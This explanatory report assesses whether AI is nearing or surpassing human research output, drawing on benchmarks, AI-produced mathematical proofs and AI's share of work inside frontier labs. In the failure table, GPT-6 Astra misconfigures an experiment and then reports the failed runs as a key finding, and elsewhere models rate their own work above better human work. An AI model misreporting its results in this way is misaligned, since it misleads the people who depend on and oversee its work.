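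Long tasks require a lot of expert time to prepare. Two specialists attempting each of fifty 32-hour tasks would need 3,200 hours, and some attempts would fail. When METR lacks enough successful attempts, it often uses an expert's estimate of how long the task takes. Nguyen and Fithian count such estimates for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks, and Cotra notes that they are more common among the long ones. The comparison with humans is therefore weakest on the long tasks, which matter most for testing the newest models.

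Cotra's forecasts show how hard the trend is to predict. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her January forecast, although she had been forecasting results on a different set of tasks.

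### FrontierMath's hardest problems

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from specialists. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has problems meant to be comparable to parts of a research project, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer measure further progress.

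The comparison with people is less direct than METR's. Specialists wrote the problems, but the score is the share a model answers correctly, and few mathematicians could solve problems from so many fields. GPT-6 Astra is probably better than any one person at that kind of work. But someone else had already chosen the questions and established that each had an answer. Mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking, although AI has now solved open problems too.

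### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested whether AI could do the jobs of its own staff. In an early attempt, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his tasks, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a later, larger study. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the researchers gave six models 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research project design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

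The graders used the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. In October the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to doing the work, because models may meet the easier requirements and miss the harder ones. Epoch AI would have rejected or returned every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

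The next round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on data-centre analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows where the models failed in the two rounds.

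| Part of research | What went wrong | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ideas | Models reused existing ideas | November |
| Designing experiments | They suggested promising directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments | October |
| Running experiments | GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output so low that 22% of runs gave no answer | October |
| Interpreting results | It reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing | October |
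| Selecting findings | Models struggled to identify the most important results | November |
| Revising | They relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work | November |

Models did better at coding and data analysis. Epoch AI removed one task, basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that work.

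Models' failures in judging work may matter more than their failures in producing it. A model that could reliably pick the best of a hundred attempts could make up for many poor ones by trying again. If a model rates its own weaker work too highly, a person has to choose, and running more copies would increase the amount that person has to review.

The study is small and covers one organisation, whose staff set the standard. The test is strict in one respect, because a new employee would normally get comments on a first draft. A model that needs one round of comments would fail but could still save its employer a lot of time. However, the test is well suited to assessing whether AI can replace a research worker, since a replacement would have to notice its own mistakes.

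### From single tasks to whole jobs

Small error rates add up over a long project. Suppose a project has ten steps, and an AI does each one correctly 95 per cent of the time. If any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, the project succeeds about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10). With fifty steps, it succeeds only 8 per cent of the time. If the AI finds and corrects half its mistakes, the ten-step project succeeds 78 per cent of the time. For the ten-step project to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

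In GPT-6 Astra's failed experiment, a wrong setting went uncaught. The setting was easy to fix, but the mistake became serious when the model treated its effects as a discovery.

Real failures are less random than this calculation assumes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were all random slips, tasks of similar difficulty should have had similar success rates. Some failures seem to come from a missing skill instead, and trying again won't fix those the way it can fix a slip.

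METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes a job difficult. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, while employees must work with other people, remember earlier decisions and find out what someone wants. METR found that AIs do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests. A program might pass every test and still be too badly organised for anyone to use.

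The ORGWorld test is designed to include some of these demands. It simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the AI must follow an organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20 per cent. Judging how close Claude Fable 5.2 is to expert level would also require knowing how many of those days a competent employee would complete.

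In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that time horizons on tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. For the same models, at 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Using the best model available on 1 September, he extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI's estimate would then be about 12 minutes.

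The true gap may be smaller. Naam estimates the longer horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from direct measurements by METR. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. If a tenth of them were, an AI would need to succeed at 89 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. But such an error would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33, and the direction of the gap fits METR's findings about messy work.

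An average can also hide a weakness that prevents an AI from doing a job. A model that scores 100 per cent on four parts of a job and zero on the fifth averages 80 per cent, but it can't do the job alone. Models also have different weaknesses. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that at launch GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A company could use each model in the fields where it is stronger, but that wouldn't help with the open-ended work at which all models fall short.

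Whether an AI system counts as expert-level depends on whether the claim is about tasks or jobs. The management professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He also notes that his definition excludes most jobs, since using a computer is only part of them. The evidence supports expert-level performance on many well-specified tasks, but gives much less support to the claim that AI can replace experts in their jobs.

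### Test scores and the later stages

Whether AI out-produces human scientists depends partly on its running costs and its speed, and METR's time horizons don't measure how long an AI takes. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent in simulations at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the newer model completes about 1.1 tasks an hour and the older one about 0.5, so output has doubled although the score has risen by only a tenth. These figures are weak evidence about research output unless the tasks are ones that researchers need done. Even if many copies of an AI completed routine tasks, people might still have to choose the questions and interpret the answers.

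Test scores are also weak evidence of recursive self-improvement. Time horizons have recently grown faster. Cotra estimates that they doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, while METR's latest figure is more than three doublings a year. A self-improvement loop could explain the faster growth, but so could more chips and staff, or changes in training. Developers have put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

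OpenAI introduced an index of self-improvement ability with GPT-5.6, which scored 57.9 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. The scores compare the models with each other, so they do not show how either would perform against OpenAI's researchers. The 16-point gain also does not show how much sooner the next model would arrive, especially if chips for experiments are scarce.

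## Scientific results that AI has produced

In the second half of 2026, AI settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It has produced fewer results in biology and medicine, and those also required laboratories and patients. The second stage, in which AI produces more science than all human researchers together, therefore looks much closer in some fields than in others.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

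The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a statement about where a certain function equals zero. It implies a very precise estimate of how many prime numbers are below any given number. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, instead of writing a conventional paper.

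Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two very different ideas that were both present in a simplified problem, and he guided the work to a full-scale version of it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He singles out Claude's suggestion for the length of a chain of transformations called theta lifts, which the argument uses to control a sum over powers of primes. Claude proposed √X steps for a sum of length X, or a thousand steps for a sum of length one million. The advances on Alpöge's timeline span 41 days, starting with an OpenAI result of 6 October.

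It is unclear whether Claude would have succeeded with a less able partner. The number theorist Persiflage does not know how much of Alpöge's record comes from skill with AI and how much from access to better models and more computation (*Initial Thoughts on RH*, 2026). This matters for the second stage because the number of such results will grow slowly if they need a rare kind of mathematician, but can grow as fast as the supply of chips if they mainly need computation.

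The proof itself is not in doubt. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and the check had four parts:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's 17 million lines of code without errors.
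3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem he proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports further checks, all without errors. He also describes a version that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted with Claude on 25 November. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length.

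Human understanding of the proof is much less advanced. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three companies' AIs, but his draft of 22 November still rests on thirteen assumptions that it does not prove outright. Persiflage reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, because producing a proof used to require understanding it and no longer does. On this view, people have only begun to learn from the proof.

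For the second stage, this means AI has solved the problem, but its contribution to the rest of mathematics depends on which ideas people or other AIs can extract from the proof. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that people value such problems partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough to judge by that standard.

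The result is also unusually good evidence of AI's ability, because people had named the problem in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that with earlier results one could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He expects the methods to carry over to anything that people can definitely test. Williams says they may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. The two views are compatible for now, because definite tests are easiest to run in those fields.

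### Hundreds of results from one release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 math problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

The release is especially informative because OpenAI also disclosed how many problems the model had attempted. In August, the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had put the cost of its solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens, but Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without success. In October it gave a total of about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The 372 on which the model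 made progress are 9 per cent of that total. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 per cent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 per cent were solutions of special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those it attempted.

Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computation. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent $0.4 million to $4 million in total, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. Even $17,000 would pay a mathematician in a rich country for only a few months.

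Many of the problems mattered to mathematicians. Leech and colleagues count 90 that were on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems, and judge at least three results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim. AI had already produced a notable counterexample in July, when Alpöge used Claude to refute the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. A long search may find a counterexample without much theory, so the large share of general proofs suggests a broader ability.

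Checking was less complete than for the Riemann hypothesis. About 42 per cent of the results came with a full Lean proof, and as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The other results depend on human readers to check them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two relied on that argument. If AIs build on one another's work faster than people can read it, errors like this could spread widely, although a complete Lean proof would stop them.

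### Computer science and infinite-dimensional spaces

In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (5 October 2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain computations are. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They had made a similar assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps by simple methods. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

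An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent alone saves about 1 per cent of the steps. A programmer would hardly notice the difference, but the result is important to theorists because many other arguments about computational hardness start from these assumptions.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved transformation of an infinite-dimensional space, keeps some smaller part of the space within itself, as a spinning globe keeps every point of its axis on the axis. (The space is a separable complex Hilbert space, and the part must be closed.) An internal model found that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such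 part.

| Result | Where the problem came from | Who found the idea | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann posed it in 1859 and Alpöge took it up | Alpöge made the plan, Claude found much of the rest | Lean and Mathlib communities, Rubinstein and others |
| OpenAI's 372 problems | OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 | The model, mostly from one prompt | Lean for 42%, human readers for the rest |
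| 3SUM and shortest paths | Standard assumptions in the field | An internal Anthropic model | Alman and Vassilevska Williams |
| Invariant subspaces | A question decades old | An internal Anthropic model | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers |

### AlphaFold and laboratory science

DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists need these shapes to understand what proteins do, and finding one in a laboratory can take years. In 2022 DeepMind released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories had determined fewer than 200,000 structures in the previous fifty years, and DeepMind had trained AlphaFold on those.

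AlphaFold shows that measuring AI research effort in equivalent human researchers, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do, can be misleading. If each of its 200 million predicted structures would have taken one researcher a year, AlphaFold did work that would have taken the world's 10 million researchers 20 years. By that count, AI produced more science than humans did in 2022. But nobody would have spent a year on most of these proteins, and biologists still turn to experiments when the fine details of a structure matter. A better measure would be the number of discoveries that scientists made with the predictions.

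More recent systems propose hypotheses. Genewein and colleagues mention work by Juraj Gottweis and others in which several AI agents hold tournaments between ideas for using existing drugs against other diseases. Some agents suggest candidates, others criticise them, and the best-ranked ideas go on to the next round. Human experts helped choose which candidates to test against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and several slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. These drugs may still not help patients, since many drugs that work on cells in a dish fail in people.

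AI has also contributed to a drug that has been tested in patients. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a molecule that acts on that target. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung function improved in the group on the highest dose and declined slightly in the placebo group. The trial mainly tested safety and was too small and short to establish how well the drug works.

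Theoretical physics is closer to mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for interactions between gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula, and the human authors verified the proof without having to run an experiment.

### Why mathematics may be years ahead of medicine

The results so far fit MacAskill and Moorhouse's view that AI will speed up mathematics much more than drug development. Genewein and colleagues list eight kinds of recent AI achievement, and drug repurposing is the only one outside mathematics and computing.

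A mathematician can give an AI thousands of problems at once, and a computer can reject bad proofs without using any materials. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that researchers can reuse what others have added to Lean's library, which makes the next proof easier to formalise. Researchers can also learn from a failed drug trial, but only after years of work with patients.

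Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. An AI that made discovery instantaneous would cut the total from twelve years to eight. It could also produce more treatments by choosing better drugs. If three in ten candidates passed their trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would yield three times as many treatments, but the first would still arrive eight years later. AI could therefore surpass people at designing drugs long before it affected the number of approved treatments.

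### Four ways to measure research output

The number of papers is the easiest measure and probably the worst. Mathematicians publish about 100,000 papers a year, so OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would be less than 1 per cent of the total, and Alpöge's proof would not count because he released it as code. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observes that researchers now use Lean to claim a theorem before they write a readable version. Papers are also becoming so easy to produce that a company could multiply its count without adding to knowledge.

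Counting solved problems works better if someone fixes the list in advance. Otherwise the solver can choose easy problems and count them afterwards. Even with a fixed list, a minor lemma counts as much as the Riemann hypothesis. A panel of experts could correct for this by weighting each result, but experts disagree, and a result's importance may take decades to appear. The panel would also have to decide whether to value the answer or the understanding that comes with it.

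The measure closest to the definition of the second stage is how much research would be lost if either AI systems or human researchers disappeared, as in Cotra's definition of parity. Experts can only estimate this loss, but it accounts for AI help that authors do not mention and for work that the remaining group would soon have done anyway.

These measures can give different results for the same year. In an invented field, the study of glass that repairs its own cracks, AIs write 6,000 papers in a year, mostly on simulated recipes, and human researchers write 2,000. From a list of 100 open problems drawn up in January, AIs solve 30 and people solve 20. In December a panel divides 1,000 points among the year's results without knowing who produced them. The AIs' work gets only 300, because most of the simulated recipes turn out to make ordinary glass.

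The panel also estimates that people alone would have earned 600 points, because AI helped with much of what they did. AIs alone would have earned 100, because nobody would have melted or broken any glass.

| Measure | AIs | People | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 6,000 | 2,000 | AIs |
| Listed problems solved | 30 | 20 | AIs |
| Experts' points | 300 | 700 | People |
| Loss if the group disappeared | 40% | 90% | People |

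AI has far exceeded human output in number of papers, but the field would suffer much more from losing its people than from losing its AIs. If robots then learned to make and test the glass, the AIs might earn 650 points on their own, and the last measure would favour them even if the number of papers never changed.

In mathematics, AI probably solved more of the famous problems settled in the second half of 2026 than human mathematicians did, but produced far fewer papers. It is harder to measure how much the field would have lost without AI. Mathematicians would have had few of that half-year's most celebrated results but would have continued most of their ordinary research, so the size of the loss depends on how much weight experts give to a few great theorems compared with tens of thousands of modest ones.

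### Whether an average over fields means anything

Any claim about "all human research" has to combine fields that AI affects very differently. Suppose AI makes mathematics 50 times as productive, laboratory biology twice as productive and clinical research 1.1 times as productive. The three fields receive 2, 48 and 50 per cent of research spending. The overall gain then depends on how one takes the average:

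| Way of averaging | Overall gain |
|---|---|
| Every field counts equally | 17.7 times |
| Fields count in proportion to spending | 2.5 times |
| The old mix of results, at lower cost | 1.4 times |

If total research output is the sum of what people and AIs produce, AI exceeds human research when the gain is above 2. The gain is above 2 by the first two methods but not by the third.

Counting every field equally is hard to defend, since splitting mathematics into algebra and analysis would raise the average. Weighting by spending makes sense if extra theorems can make up for a shortage of cures. The third method suits goals that need results from every field in fixed proportions, as with Jones's weak links. A patient waiting for a treatment would care only about the 1.1 figure. Separate dates for each field would therefore be more informative than one date for all of science, and a forecast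 that gives one date should at least state its weights.

### Who chooses the questions

One objection is that people still choose what to work on. People posed every problem in the table of mathematical results above, and Riemann posed his more than a century before there was a computer that could help. Choosing a question can be a larger contribution than answering it, and in Epoch AI's tests, models tended to reuse existing ideas when they designed research. AI might then be a powerful tool for finishing research programmes that people began.

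AI's reliance on people to choose its questions matters less for the second stage than it may seem. Many doctoral students get their questions from a supervisor, and mathematicians still count the theorems as the students' own. Writing a prompt takes minutes, and there is no immediate shortage of good questions. After OpenAI's October release, more than 3,600 problems on its list still had no reported progress from its model. AI could solve such problems for a long time without anyone posing a new one, so it could out-produce human mathematicians while people still decided what it worked on.

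There are also early signs that AI can depart from the question it receives. Anthropic describes a case in which a request led Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it found another result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. It offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, and Claude formalised it in Lean with another member of staff. The discovery was accidental and still began with a human question, but human researchers also often find new problems while failing to solve old ones.

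The objection is stronger over longer periods. Riemann's question has guided a great deal of mathematics for more than 150 years, and no AI has had time to show that it can pose one as fruitful. If AI solves the problems that people already consider worth solving, further progress will depend more on choosing new ones. People might then contribute more to mathematics than they do now, unless AI has also learned to choose good problems.

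## How much of AI research AI does inside the companies

People at AI companies still choose most of the research questions, as they do in mathematics, but AI does a growing share of the work of answering them. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this in 2026, and METR examined some of Anthropic's internal data. It is much easier to find out how much work AI does at these companies than how much sooner the next model arrives as a result.

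### Code at Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase. Company leaders have put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

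A typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would have merged 800 in that quarter of 2026, with Claude writing at least 640 of them. At most 100 of Claude's lines could have replaced code the engineer used to write, so at least 540 are extra.

Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably not have paid anyone to spend four years on those errors, so the fixes were probably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived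 yet.

### The 26 per cent that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure that covers research as well as code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. By this measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of the measured work reached AL5.

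IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company arrived at the figure:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
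4. A separate Claude model gave each kind a level on the scale.

Claude was therefore grading Claude's work, and Epoch AI has found that models tend to prefer their own output to better human work. The sudden rise is also partly an effect of the threshold, so it doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved a quarter of it up to AL4 within months.

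The sample is also limited because it consists of tasks that people were doing in July 2026, when AI had already changed what they worked on. If agents make it easy to run and monitor many small experiments, staff will run more of them, and the share of work that AI leads will rise even if older kinds of work take people as long as before.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The company uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set a deadline for reaching this goal, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

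OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system is meant to advance deep learning, the technique behind current models, and alignment, the work of making AI act as its developers intend. OpenAI plans to have humans supervise it, so the company could meet this goal without fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, which it says it does not yet know how to reach safely.

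OpenAI relied on its own measurements to declare that the intern had arrived. Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The intern therefore often needs help to complete a day's work, which is consistent with a definition that includes human direction.

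As of mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less than one. These figures are for running time, so a day an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as a day in which it does a week's work. eWeek points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

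The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI presumably pays less than that, but it still seems to value the agents highly. Researchers also have little reason to limit their use, since they don't pay for it themselves.

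OpenAI also classified what the agents were doing. In January they mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they did much more troubleshooting and monitoring of experiments, and one team had stopped holding help sessions for researchers. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the tokens agents produced. But deciding to cancel an experiment takes only a few words, while the code for running it may take thousands, so planning will look small when measured in tokens, whoever does it.

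### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested several parts of research separately. In one test, a model gets code that trains a small AI and has to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what it does. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how slow the original code is, so real training would not become 52 times as fast.

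A more open-ended experiment tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The solution did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

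Anthropic also looked at moments in real projects when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model that knew how the session had turned out then compared their suggestions with the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the researcher in 51 per cent of 129 cases, and Claude Mythos Preview in 64 per cent.

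These were cases in which people had chosen badly. In 127 others, where the researcher's next move was already strong, models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If people choose badly in a quarter of all research decisions, a model that beats them in 64 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest would beat them in 31 per cent overall. It would be useful to a researcher who is stuck, but the company would do worse if it let the model make every decision.

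The *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 describes a similar division of labour across the industry. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. AISI uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for the full automation of this process, and none of the evidence from Anthropic or OpenAI shows full automation.

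### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to these figures. If AI makes 80 per cent of a job instantaneous, the whole job becomes at most five times as fast. In general, if tasks that used to take a share s of the time become k times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a machine. If s is 0.8 and k is 10, the overall speedup is 3.6 times.

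The speedup from Claude's share of the code must be less than five times, because writing code is only part of a researcher's job. If coding used to take half the time and AI now does 80 per cent of it, AI has taken over 40 per cent of the job, and the speedup is at most 1.7 times. If people spend a quarter of the time they save on checking the AI's code, the speedup falls to 1.4 times. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck.

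The number of products a company finishes can therefore increase much less than the amount of code it writes. Suppose coding takes 36 per cent of the work of making a software release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast. If nothing else changes, the company can make only 30 per cent more releases. Even instantaneous coding would let it make only 56 per cent more.

The limit on the speedup rises as AI learns to do more of the job. Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up its research even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, because setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5 per cent, research could go at most 20 times faster. But when experiments are easier to run, people have more results to judge. Anthropic's staff already have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so setting the direction may take much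 more than 5 per cent of the time the work took before AI, and the experiments also need chips.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them may be far off. In a 2025 trial, METR studied 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each of their 246 tasks. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by about 20 per cent.

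That result is now mostly of historical interest, because the developers used the models of early 2025. METR tried to update it, but reported in February (METR, 2026) that many more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure how long a task took when a developer ran several agents at once. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how large the speed-up was.

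Refusals distort the result because the people who benefit most from AI are the most reluctant to give it up. If AI halves the working time of five developers and saves another five no time, the average saving is 25 per cent. If four of the first group refuse to take part, the average among the remaining six is about 8 per cent. Finding people for a fair comparison gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

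Surveys avoid this problem, but they again depend on people judging their own gains accurately. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer from 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. If they overestimated by the same factor as the developers in METR's trial, the true gain would be about 2.7 times, though there is no reason to expect the error to be the same. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower than fourfold.

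In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR (2026) also ran its own survey, which asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced. The distinction matters for work such as Claude's 800 fixes, which it made far faster than a person could have but which nobody would otherwise have made. METR considers surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence.

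### The pace of progress at Anthropic

A better approach is to measure how fast the models improve instead of how people work. A small team from METR spent 11 weeks doing this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team studied test scores of released and unreleased models, data on training computation and staffing, and staff surveys (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It also interviewed about 15 employees.

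*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

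Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later pace look faster by comparison. However, the newest unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump, and an outsider who saw only released models would have missed this.

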